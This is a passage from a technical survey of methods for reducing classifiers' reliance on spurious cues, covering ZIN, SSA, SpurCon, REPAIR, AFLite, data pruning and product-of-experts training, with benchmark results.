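In the methods so far, a person names the cue. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an algorithm can't identify the cue from inputs and labels alone without further assumptions.

Their example is a set of coloured digits with two labels. The shape matches the label 75% of the time and the colour matches it 85% of the time. The data come from two sources of equal size, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. The shape may define the label, with some errors, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. Or the colour could define the label, with some errors, while the shape matches it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. Each combination of shape, colour and label is as frequent under the first process as under the second. The bias variable is colour in the first case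 and shape in the second, so no algorithm that is given only the pooled data can be right in both.

Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any pooled data of this kind, another process with a different signal would have produced the same distribution, so more data would not help tell the two processes apart.

They also tested existing methods on both versions of the digits. The misleading feature matched the label in only 10% of test examples.

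| Method | Test accuracy when shape defines the label | Test accuracy when colour defines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, given the sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL splits the data using an ordinarily trained network, assuming that this network has learned the bias. The assumption suits the usual benchmark, where colour is the bias, but EIIL fails when colour is the signal. Its 67.2% is therefore evidence that the assumption fits that benchmark, rather than that EIIL can discover biases in general. Only the method given the true sources did well in both cases.

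Side information can take the place of known sources. Lin and colleagues suggest details that often accompany an example, such as the time and place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns to split the data by these details so that the unreliable features show up as unstable, while the main model learns to avoid such features. For this to identify the signal, the side information has to meet two conditions:

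- Once the signal is known, the side information adds nothing about the label.
- For every bias cue, some split based on the side information changes the relation between the cue and the label.

ZIN discards part of the signal if the first condition fails, and keeps a bias if the second fails. A photograph's location could meet both conditions if the mix of cows on grass and cows on sand differs between places. A caption that names the animal would fail the first condition. A split that can depend freely on the training inputs and labels would also fail it, because the split could sort the examples by label and make even the signal look unstable. Lin and colleagues count EIIL's split as one of these.

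ZIN was tested on CelebA photographs chosen so that gender predicted whether a person was smiling. It had no access to the gender labels and used other annotations instead, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. The lowest accuracy across the test sets was 47.6% for both ordinary training and ZIN with one annotation, 63.5% for ZIN with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which smiling probably makes more likely, so the first condition may not have held exactly.

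A test on satellite data shows that condition more clearly. Models trained on other continents had to identify the type of land cover in Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, ZIN with location 66.1%, and ZIN with climate data 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate data to climate itself helping to predict land cover. EIIL scored 64.8% without any side information, so its assumption about the ordinary network may have held here.

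The guarantee for ZIN covers choosing among given features and learning linear combinations of them, but not learning features from raw images with a deep network. Lin and colleagues note that this last problem is open even when the sources are known.

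## Training a bias predictor from a small labelled set

The impossibility result of Lin and colleagues applies when nobody has labelled the cue. Labelling b on even a small part of the data removes the ambiguity, and a bias predictor can then label the rest. In many debiasing experiments, researchers already had such labels for the validation data but used them only to choose training settings. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam and colleagues also used them to train a bias predictor.

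Their method, SSA, needs a small set of examples labelled with both y and the bias variable b, and a large set labelled with y only. The experiments use the validation sets of standard datasets as the small sets and the training sets as the large ones. For CelebA, the small set has 19,867 portraits with known hair colour and gender, and the large set has 162,770 portraits for which SSA is given only the hair colour label.

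### How the predictor learns

The predictor is a pretrained network of the same type as the final classifier. It takes an image or text and returns a probability for each value of b. Half of the small set is used to train it and the other half to check it.

The large set helps too, although it has no labels for b. When the predictor gives "man" or "woman" a high enough probability for a portrait, training treats that guess as the correct label. This technique, called pseudo-labelling, lets the predictor learn from many more portraits than the small set contains. But a confident mistake also becomes a training label, which makes the predictor more confident in it.

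Nam and colleagues divide the large set into three parts and train three predictors, so that no example gets its final label from a model that trained on it. Each predictor learns from half of the labelled set and two of the parts, then labels the remaining part.

The rare groups need a further safeguard because the predictor can learn the original spurious correlation in reverse, using blond hair as a cue for "woman". When Nam and colleagues trained it on labelled portraits alone, using 10% of the small set, it classified the gender of 97.0% of blond women correctly but only 70.4% of blond men. Pseudo-labelling can widen this gap because examples from common groups tend to reach high confidence sooner.

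SSA therefore uses a separate confidence threshold for each group, where an example's group combines its known label y with its guessed value of b. The threshold is 0.95 for g_min, the rarest group in the labelled half. Every other group g gets the lowest threshold τ_g that satisfies

|L(g)| + |U(g, τ_g)| ≤ |L(g_min)| + |U(g_min, 0.95)|

where L(g) contains the labelled training examples in group g, and U(g, τ) contains the unlabelled examples that the predictor places in group g with a probability of at least τ. This stops the common groups from outnumbering the rarest one.

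Separate thresholds make a large difference on CelebA. With 5% of the small set, the predictor had 4 labelled blond men to learn from, and the two unlabelled parts contained another 906. A single threshold accepted 45,897 portraits pseudo-labelled as non-blond women and 712 as blond men. It also accepted 15,344 as blond women, although the two parts contain only 15,240, so some of these must have been men. With separate thresholds, the predictor trained on between 501 and 716 examples per group, or about 2,400 of the more than 108,000 portraits.

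The next table shows how often the predictor identified gender correctly when it had 10% of the small set.

| Training of the predictor | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled portraits only | 90.2% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 70.4% |
| With pseudo-labels, single threshold | 94.2% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 76.4% |
| With pseudo-labels, separate thresholds (SSA) | 89.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 83.6% |
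| SSA without dividing the large set | 86.9% | 91.5% | 94.9% | 76.3% |

Separate thresholds raised accuracy on blond men by 7.2 points and lowered it on every other group. With only 5% of the small set, they raised accuracy by 7.9 points on blond men and lowered it by 8.9 points on non-blond women. Dividing the large set also helped on CelebA but made little difference on Waterbirds, where the predictor's worst-group accuracy was 92.1% with the division and 91.3% without it.

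After training, the bias predictor assigns a hard label for b to every example in the large set. Group DRO then trains the final classifier using groups based on these predicted labels, and its settings are chosen using the true groups in the small set.

### Accuracy of the final classifier

Nam and colleagues compared SSA with ordinary training and with four methods that don't use labels for b during training: Learning from Failure, EIIL, CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT). CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the examples with the highest losses. JTT trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. All of the methods used labels for b in the validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

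| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% (91.2%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 58.8% (92.5%) |
| EIIL | 78.7% (96.9%) | 83.3% (91.9%) | 70.9% (79.4%) | 67.0% (90.5%) |
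| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| SSA, 5% of the small set | 87.1% (92.6%) | 86.7% (92.8%) | 76.5% (80.4%) | 69.5% (89.1%) |
| SSA, whole small set | 89.0% (92.2%) | 89.8% (92.8%) | 76.6% (79.9%) | 69.9% (88.2%) |
| Group DRO, all true labels | 89.2% (91.8%) | 88.5% (93.1%) | 76.6% (81.4%) | 69.1% (87.7%) |

With the whole small labelled set, SSA matched Group DRO trained with full labels. Its lead over Group DRO on CelebA is about the size of the variation between training runs. SSA's average accuracy was 2.5 to 5.1 points lower than that of ordinary training, about the same drop as Group DRO's. The guessed labels also worked with a different final stage, which makes the features of examples with the same y but different b more similar. This version reached a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 87.6% with guessed labels and 87.4% with true ones.

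SSA's advantage over JTT was 8.7 points on CelebA but only 0.6 on CivilComments. One reason may be that on CivilComments SSA predicts only whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim", while the test groups treat each identity separately. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. Toxic comments are much rarer than non-toxic ones for every identity, so the main imbalance is between the two labels, and correcting it doesn't require b.

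### What the bias labels cost

For CelebA, 5% of the small set is 993 labelled portraits, out of 182,637 portraits in the two sets together. With only those labels, SSA came within 1.8 points of full labelling. For MultiNLI, it came within 0.1 points with 4,123 labelled sentence pairs out of 288,637. SSA also did better than JTT with few labels. When each had only 5% of the Waterbirds validation set, worst-group accuracy was 87.1% for SSA and 76.0% for JTT.

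The method probably depends on somewhat more labelled data than these budgets include, because Nam and colleagues took the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters for their final image classifiers from the JTT paper, whose results relied on the whole labelled validation set.

Results on Waterbirds also understate how many labels would normally be needed. Jo and colleagues list 133 waterbirds on land among its 1,199 validation images, but only 56 among its 4,795 training images. With 10% of the validation set, SSA's predictor learned from 58 labelled images, including 6 from the worst group. A random sample of 58 training images would include, on average, fewer than one waterbird on land. CelebA is a fairer test because blond men make up about 0.9% of both sets.

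Annotators can save effort by using the labels y they already have. To find ten blond men, they would need to check about 1,170 random CelebA portraits, but only about 175 if they looked just at portraits of blond people. MultiNLI needs no annotators, because a word search can find the negation words. The MultiNLI experiment shows that the predictor works, but the saving in labels is artificial.

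SSA also needs more computing time. On CelebA, the three predictors took 6 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 12 hours for Group DRO. On Waterbirds, they took 9 hours, compared with 2.3 for Group DRO.

### Using pretrained features

Large pretrained networks can make it unnecessary to train a predictor at all. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, use CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and its medical counterpart BiomedCLIP. Both convert an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector. An annotator picks ten examples from each group, so two classes and two values of b require 40 examples. Averaging the 20 vectors for each value of b gives a prototype μ_b, and every other image, with vector z, gets the value whose prototype is most similar:

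b̂ = argmax_b cos(z, μ_b)

The next table shows how well this works on Waterbirds and two medical datasets. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the label is a collapsed lung and the cue is a support device such as a chest tube. In ISIC 2020, the label is whether a skin lesion is malignant and the cue is a ruler in the image. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the cue scores higher than a random image without it. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy for a simple classifier on the frozen features, the same classifier with weights based on the predicted groups, and the full SpurCon method. SpurCon also trains a small network to bring together images that differ in the cue but share the label and, where possible, the patient.

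| Dataset | AUC for the cue | Simple classifier | With weights | SpurCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95.4% | 58.1% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CheXpert | 97.3% | 35.6% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| ISIC 2020 | 80.9% | 0.0% | 58.6% | 65.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the weights, so the predicted labels were useful. But a predictor can have a high AUC and still make many errors in a rare group. In the combined training and validation data for CheXpert, 690 scans show a collapsed lung and no device. The predictor placed only 307 scans in this group, so it mislabelled at least 383 of the 690.

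The work also involves more than labelling forty images, since someone has to find the examples. Only about one in 80 of the CheXpert scans without a finding shows a device, so an annotator without other information would have to look through about 800 of them to find ten. A few annotation mistakes seem to do little harm. On ISIC 2020, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.0% when 10% of the annotations were wrong, and to 58.9% when 20% were wrong.

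Comparing an image with two averages works only if the cue separates the feature vectors in a simple way. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted patients' race at close to chance from the features of almost all the models. A linear classifier also failed for some models, but a small neural network succeeded. A simple bias predictor could therefore miss a cue that the main model can use.

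Clustering is another simple way to fill in missing labels. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) clusters images by their raw pixels and uses the known labels in each cluster to label the rest. With only 5% of the labels known, this preserved part of the fairness benefit of full labelling, but it was less reliable on the more complex image sets.

### Using the labels without predicting b

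The small set can also be used to debias the classifier directly. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on group-balanced data. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for DFR when the balanced data come from the validation set. SSA's figures are 89.0% and 89.8%. DFR's better result on Waterbirds may be partly due to the validation set, which contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set.

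Jo and colleagues instead weight each training example by its similarity to bias-conflicting validation examples. Their method, POTER, also uses frozen pretrained features. For each class, it uses optimal transport to find the way of moving the training examples' feature vectors onto those of the validation examples that minimises the total squared distance. This also gives each training example i a number f_i, which measures how that total would change if the example counted for more. The weight is proportional to exp(−f_i/τ), so examples that resemble the bias-conflicting ones get larger weights, and τ controls how much larger.

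On Waterbirds, the average weight was 6.3 for landbirds on water and 10.2 for waterbirds on land, compared with 6.5 and 21.4 under group balancing. The weights also vary within a group. For example, a waterbird in front of both land and water gets more weight than one on open water.

POTER has the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (90.9%) and CelebA (90.4%) among the methods that Jo and colleagues list as using only validation labels for b. Their list does not include DFR with validation data. On CivilComments, POTER scored 71.0%, compared with 72.9% for the best method. POTER's lead over SSA is under two points on all three datasets, and most of the figures for the other methods come from the original papers, so the ranking is uncertain.

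The difference is much larger when some of the class labels y are wrong. After Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels, worst-group accuracy was 85.3% for POTER and 52.2% for Group DRO, even though Group DRO had labels for b on the training data. Mislabelled examples keep a high loss, so Group DRO concentrates on them. SSA would probably have the same problem, because its last step is Group DRO.

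### What makes these cases easy

In all these experiments, someone had already named the cue. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that even methods that infer the groups need validation labels to specify which bias to address.

The cues also have only two values, and for most of them, such as whether a ruler is in the picture, it is clear which value applies. Delzer and Bender found no such natural division for background colour or object size, so they arbitrarily assigned one value to a specific colour or size and the other to everything else. A predictor can learn this division, but weights based on it won't remove an association between the label and differences among the colours or sizes grouped as "everything else".

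The small set also contained examples from every group. Jo and colleagues describe validation sets with whole groups missing as an open challenge for their method. The labelled examples must also resemble the data the classifier will be used on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* includes a version of CelebA in which the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear them in testing. Group DRO used the true gender labels for the whole training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 59.8% on this version, compared with 89.3% on the original.

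A dataset is less likely to contain examples from every group as the number of groups grows. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) raises this objection to group-based methods, because each additional cue makes the groups smaller. Five two-valued cues and two classes give 64 groups. For ImageNet, a single cue with 50 values would give 50,000 groups, averaging about 26 photographs each.

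## Scoring examples by how well the cue alone predicts the label

A method can work without groups or labels for b if someone supplies a feature that contains the cue, such as the colour of the ground, the length of a text, or a question without its picture. A bias-only model is trained on this feature, and an example's score is the probability that the model gives to the true label. A high score means the cue alone predicts the label well. One can then remove the high-scoring examples, or keep them and limit what the main model learns from them.

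### Bias as shared information

Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, take the first route. They begin by measuring how strongly a feature Z is associated with the label Y in a dataset:

bias = I(Z;Y) / H(Y)

The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label of a randomly chosen example. The mutual information I(Z;Y) is how much knowing the feature Z reduces this uncertainty on average. The ratio I(Z;Y)/H(Y) is 0 if the feature gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label.

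For the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, H(Y) is one bit because the animals are equally common. Knowing the ground leaves −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or 0.29 bits, of uncertainty, so the bias towards the ground is 0.71. Other features in the same photographs have different biases. The bias is 0.28 for the fence that appears in 80% of cow photographs and 20% of camel photographs.

With real images, Z is a long list of numbers and the mutual information is hard to calculate. Li and Vasconcelos therefore train a linear classifier to predict the label from Z and use its average loss R as the remaining uncertainty, so the bias becomes 1 − R/H(Y). A linear classifier can miss some of the information about the label in Z, which makes the bias estimate too low.

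### A game between a classifier and the weights

REPAIR then looks for example weights that make this bias as small as possible, while the classifier keeps looking for any bias that remains:

min_w max_θ [1 − R(w, θ) / H_w(Y)]

Here w stands for the weights, each between 0 and 1, and θ for the classifier's parameters. R(w, θ) is the weighted average loss, and H_w(Y) is the entropy of the labels after weighting. The algorithm alternates between improving the classifier and changing the weights to make the classifier's task harder. If the labels are equally common, the second step raises the weight of every example whose loss is above the weighted average and lowers the weight of the rest.

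In the cow and camel data, the classifier starts 95% confident that an animal on grass is a cow. Its loss is 0.07 bits on a usual photograph and 4.32 bits on an unusual one, with an average of 0.29. The weights of the 950 usual photographs therefore fall and those of the 50 unusual ones rise, which makes the classifier less confident. The game ends when an unusual photograph has 19 times the weight of a usual one, the same ratio as the exact weights calculated earlier, 10 and 0.526. The ground then no longer predicts the animal, and every photograph has a loss of one bit.

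Other weights would also solve the game, because only each group's total weight matters. REPAIR could give full weight to 25 of the cows on grass and none to the other 450, and the objective would have the same value whichever 25 it chose.

Li and Vasconcelos mostly use the weights to select a smaller dataset. They compare four rules with keeping a random half of the examples:

- keep every example with a weight of at least 0.5;
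- keep the half with the largest weights;
- keep the half with the largest weights in each class;
- keep each example with a probability equal to its weight.

These rules can produce very different datasets. Suppose the unusual photographs have a weight of 1 and the usual ones 1/19. Keeping each photograph with a probability equal to its weight leaves all 50 unusual ones and about 50 usual ones, so the dataset is balanced. Keeping the top half by weight leaves all 50 unusual ones and 450 usual ones, so the bias falls only from 0.71 to 0.53. Applying the threshold leaves only the unusual photographs. Every cow then stands on sand and every camel on grass, so the bias is 1, in the opposite direction.

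In the tests by Li and Vasconcelos, the cue varied continuously, and the threshold did much better than in this example. They built Colored MNIST by giving each handwritten digit a colour drawn from a normal distribution around an average colour for that digit. A narrower distribution makes the colour reveal more about the digit. At the strongest bias, a network trained on these images did little better than chance on the original grey digits, much like the one trained on Biased MNIST. Compared with a random half, all four rules reduced the bias and improved accuracy on grey digits. The threshold and the overall top half reduced the bias most when it was strong.

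REPAIR calculated its weights from the training and test sets combined, so that both would have the same distribution afterwards. This makes sense for repairing a benchmark, but a developer training a model for new data doesn't have the test labels, which limits what these experiments show about training.

### Static cues in video

A network that recognises actions in video should learn from movement, but a single frame often reveals the action, as when a pool table suggests billiards. Li and Vasconcelos treated this single-frame information as the cue and used the features that an ImageNet-trained network computes from single frames as Z. Clips of billiards and harp playing were among the videos with low weights, while clips of people pushing each other tended to get high weights.

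They then measured how much accuracy three video networks lost when the data came from REPAIR instead of a random selection of the same size. The table shows the loss in percentage points, averaged over selections of 25%, 50% and 75% of each dataset.

| Network | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2D, which classifies single frames and averages the results | 21.3 | 23.6 | 14.6 |
| TSN, which combines several short snippets | 11.5 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
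| I3D, which processes space and time together | 6.5 | 15.5 | 12.8 |

C2D did better than TSN on the full UCF101 dataset, but TSN did better after REPAIR removed half or three quarters of the videos. Rankings on the original dataset may therefore partly reflect how well networks use static cues. However, C2D has the same architecture and pretraining as the network that supplied Z, so REPAIR kept videos that would be hard for a network like C2D.

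Transfer to another dataset is a better test, because the second dataset probably has different static cues. Li and Vasconcelos trained I3D on 12 actions from Kinetics, which comes from YouTube, and tested it on the same actions in HMDB51, which comes from films and other sources. Mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks the right videos for each action, was 61.5% when they trained on all the data. When they trained on only the 75%, 50% and 25% of videos with the largest weights, it was 63.5%, 63.1% and 63.2% respectively.

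This is a small gain, and removing more of the bias didn't make it larger. It also wasn't compared with random selection, but a separate measurement was. Li and Vasconcelos played clips forwards and backwards and measured the distance between I3D's features for the two versions, which should barely differ if the network ignores movement. After training on a quarter of Kinetics, the average distance was 3.83 with REPAIR and 3.59 with random selection, compared with 3.67 for the full dataset. So REPAIR's selection seems to have made the network slightly more sensitive to the order of events.

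### An easy example need not be a biased one

A pool table is good evidence of billiards. Li and Vasconcelos acknowledge that bias towards a feature is not bad in itself, since recognising a scene may require recognising the objects in it. But their frame features include the table, the player's posture and the room, and REPAIR penalises them all alike.

The score is a measure of bias only if the feature contains the cue and little else. Suppose the classifier sees both the ground and the shape of the animal, and a clearly visible shape multiplies the odds by 100. It then gives these probabilities to the label "cow":

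| Photograph labelled "cow" | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|
| Clear cow on grass | 99.9% |
| Cow hidden by fog, on grass | 95% |
| Clear cow on sand | 84% |
| Clear camel on sand, labelled "cow" by mistake | 0.05% |

A method that removes the easiest examples first would start with the clear photograph of a cow on grass, even though the network can learn something about cows from it. It would remove the labelling mistake last. The foggy photograph is probably the most harmful of the three correctly labelled ones, because the network can learn only the grass from it, but the method would remove it after the clear one.

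Adversarial filtering is especially exposed to this objection, since it doesn't require anyone to name a cue. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the algorithm, AFLite, for a set of commonsense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on other tasks. For SNLI, an earlier dataset with the same three labels as MultiNLI, they trained a language network on 10% of the sentence pairs. They set those pairs aside and used the network's features for the others. AFLite then repeats three steps:

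1. It splits the data at random many times, each time training a linear classifier on one part and testing it on the other.
2. It scores each example by how often the classifiers predicted its label correctly when they had not trained on it.
3. It removes a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples, provided that their scores are above a threshold.

It stops when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

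This reduced SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues tested models trained on the smaller set on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, such as "the cat caught the mouse" and "the mouse caught the cat". A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets pairs like this wrong. The next table shows accuracy on the three types of non-entailed pairs in HANS.

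| Training data | Same words, different order | Part of the first sentence | Complete clause of the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| AFLite's 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered data gave better results than training on three times as much unfiltered data. But this evaluation left out the entailed pairs, so a model that simply predicted "entailment" less often would also have improved. On seven other categories of test pairs, using the filtered data instead of the full data changed scores by anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.1.

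There are also signs that AFLite removes good examples. A stricter threshold left 92,000 training pairs, and a network's accuracy fell from 92.6% for the original dataset to 62.6% on the filtered validation data. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples. In ImageNet, AFLite kept an image of a monarch butterfly's cocoon and removed many images of more typical butterflies, although the wing pattern is surely part of the signal.

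For images, the loss of data outweighed any benefit. Le Bras and colleagues trained a network on 40% of ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Accuracy was 10.4% when AFLite selected the 40% and 8.5% when it was selected at random, but 20.6% with the full dataset.

### Separating an easy cue from an easy signal

Mulchandani and Kim (2025) also remove training examples in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, and report state-of-the-art results in settings where the cue is identifiable. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026), Mulchandani and Kim found that even a few examples with an easy cue and a difficult signal can make a network rely mainly on the cue. The cow in the fog is one such example. The finding suggests judging the difficulty of the cue and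 the signal separately.

Fazla and Hashemi show why a single score based on the loss can't do this. In their simplified mathematical model of training, the cue has strength β_s, the signal has strength β_c, and α is the share of bias-aligned examples. If β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, then early in training every bias-aligned example has a lower loss than random guessing would give, and every bias-conflicting example has a higher one, however clear its signal is. For the cows and camels, α is 0.95, so this happens if the ground is more than about 11% stronger than the animal's shape.

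Their method trains two networks, the first of which is meant to learn the cue. After each pass through the data, each example gets the weight exp(−loss/median loss), so examples with low loss count more in the first network's training. The second network learns to predict what the first one's predictions leave unexplained. Each example's average loss over training then gives one score for the cue and another for the signal.

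The method first selects the examples that are hard for the first network, which are probably bias-conflicting. If there is room for more, it adds bias-aligned examples according to their score for the signal. For a large selection, it takes those with the clearest signal, which leaves out cases like the foggy cow. For a small one, it takes examples of varying difficulty.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training with balanced classes on a tenth of the data. EL2N is a common difficulty score based on the error in a network's predicted probabilities. The coloured digits have a bias of 99.5%, and MetaShift and UrbanCars-B contain photographs.

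| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest tenth by EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random tenth balanced by true groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Tenth chosen with two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Keeping the hardest examples worked well on Waterbirds but was much worse than a random selection on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. It may have worked on Waterbirds because only about 5% of the training images are bias-conflicting, so the hardest tenth could contain nearly all of them plus a similar number of others. Fazla and Hashemi also cite *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) as evidence that common difficulty scores don't reliably lead to high worst-group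 accuracy.

The two-score method did about as well as balancing by the true groups, or better, without group labels or a supplied feature for the cue. It assumes that the network learns the cue before the signal, so it would presumably fail when the signal is easier to learn than the cue, as EIIL did when colour defined the label.

Loss-based scores also change during training, because a large network eventually fits the bias-conflicting examples too. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids this by applying a fixed perturbation to the inputs of a fully trained network. Predictions based on the shared cue tend to stay the same, while memorised ones flip far more often. Rebalancing the training data with this information raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. *Better than Balancing* uses data attribution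 instead of difficulty, estimating how individual training examples affect a model's predictions and removing those that contribute most to reliance on the cue.

### Keeping the examples in language tasks

In language tasks, it is often easy to build a feature that contains the cue but too little of the signal to solve the task properly. A hypothesis-only model for SNLI or MultiNLI receives just the second sentence of each pair, so it can't determine whether the first sentence entails it. It can still use cues such as a negation word, which suggests a contradiction. Le Bras and colleagues found that such a model reached 72.0% accuracy on SNLI, compared with about 33% for guessing. A word-overlap model instead receives a few numbers, such as the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first.

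In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) train a bias-only model of this kind, fix its parameters, and use its predictions while training the main model. They use only the main model at test time. Let b_j be the bias-only model's probability for label j, p_j the main model's probability, and y the true label.

In this notation, the inverse weights derived earlier are p(y)/b_y, which is proportional to 1/b_y if the labels are equally common. Clark and colleagues use a milder weight, 1 − b_y. The choice makes no difference for the cows and camels, because 0.95 and 0.05 have the same ratio as 1/0.05 and 1/0.95, but one of their experiments shows that it can matter a lot with three labels.

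Clark and colleagues added a digit to the start of the second sentence in MultiNLI pairs. The digit named the correct label only 3% of the time, so it almost ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the true label a probability of about 48.5% for most pairs and 3% for the exceptions, where the digit was correct. With the weights 1 − b_y, an exception counts only 1.9 times as much as another pair, whereas with exact inverse weights it would count 16 times as much. The exceptions' share of the total weight therefore rises from 3% to only 5.5%, when it should be a third. Clark and colleagues interpret the poor result as a general weakness of reweighting, which needs some examples without the bias, but the 1 − b_y formula probably contributed. Exact weights would have made the digit and the label independent while keeping about 24% of the effective sample size, which is still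 a lot of data for a set as large as MultiNLI.

A product of experts is the method, mentioned earlier, of multiplying the two models' probabilities during training:

p̂_j ∝ p_j b_j, or equivalently p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The softmax function rescales the products so that they sum to one. The strength of the training signal for the true label is 1 − p̂_y. For a main model that has learned nothing, p̂_y equals b_y, so the signal is 0.05 for a cow on grass and 0.95 for a cow on sand. At that point, the method acts like weighting each example by 1 − b_y. Later, the signal also depends on what the main model has learned. When the main model is 95% confident that a cow on sand is a cow, the combined prediction for "cow" is only 50%, so training continues to push the main model towards "cow".

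The product assumes that signal and cue are independent among examples with the same label. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using a version of the data in which a second mark at the end of the sentence showed whether the digit was usually right or completely random. When the digit was random, the main model should have ignored it and assigned an average probability of 33% to the label the digit indicated. It assigned 22.5% instead, because it had learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution in such cases. This improves the combined prediction during training, but when the main model is used alone, it is biased against the label the digit indicates.

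Learned-Mixin allows the main model to decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The network learns the factor g(x), which can't be negative, along with everything else. In the same test, g(x) was 0.00 when the digit was random and 1.91 otherwise, and the average probability for the label named by the digit was 34.5%. But the network can also set g(x) to zero everywhere and learn the bias itself. A variant, Learned-Mixin +H, discourages this by penalizing the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b), which is highest when g(x) is zero.

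The table shows accuracy with randomised digits, which is unbiased accuracy for this cue. The last row shows the accuracy after training without the bias.

| Training | Digit usually right | Digit rules out a label | Reliability depends on a second mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Weights 1 − b_y | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
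| Learned-Mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Unbiased data | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

On data with naturally occurring biases, Learned-Mixin +H produced the largest gains, but it had an unfair advantage because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of its penalty using the test set. They had no suitable validation data, and they acknowledge tuning on the test set as an important caveat.

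Tuning the penalty matters more on some tasks than on others. In VQA-CP, a visual question answering dataset, the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. For example, the most common answer to "What sport..." is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. The bias-only model took the question type as input. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% with plain Learned-Mixin and to 52.1% with the penalty, so most of the gain didn't depend on tuning. Adversarial SQuAD contains misleading sentences that resemble the question but don't answer it. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 42.5% for ordinary training, 42.3% for Learned-Mixin and 51.8% with the tuned penalty. The product of experts, which has no penalty to tune, reached 47.2%. Even that result benefited from knowledge of the test, because the bias-only model ignored pronouns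 and numbers, which the misleading sentences never copy from the question.

### Learning from biased examples with less confidence

All these methods limit how much the main model learns from examples that the bias-only model already gets right. Clark and colleagues note that this effectively reduces the amount of training data. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) introduces confidence regularisation, which keeps these examples in use but gives them less certain labels.

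The method first trains a teacher, a copy of the main model, in the ordinary way. It then softens the teacher's predicted probabilities t_j according to the bias-only model's score b_y:

s_j = t_j^(1 − b_y) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − b_y)

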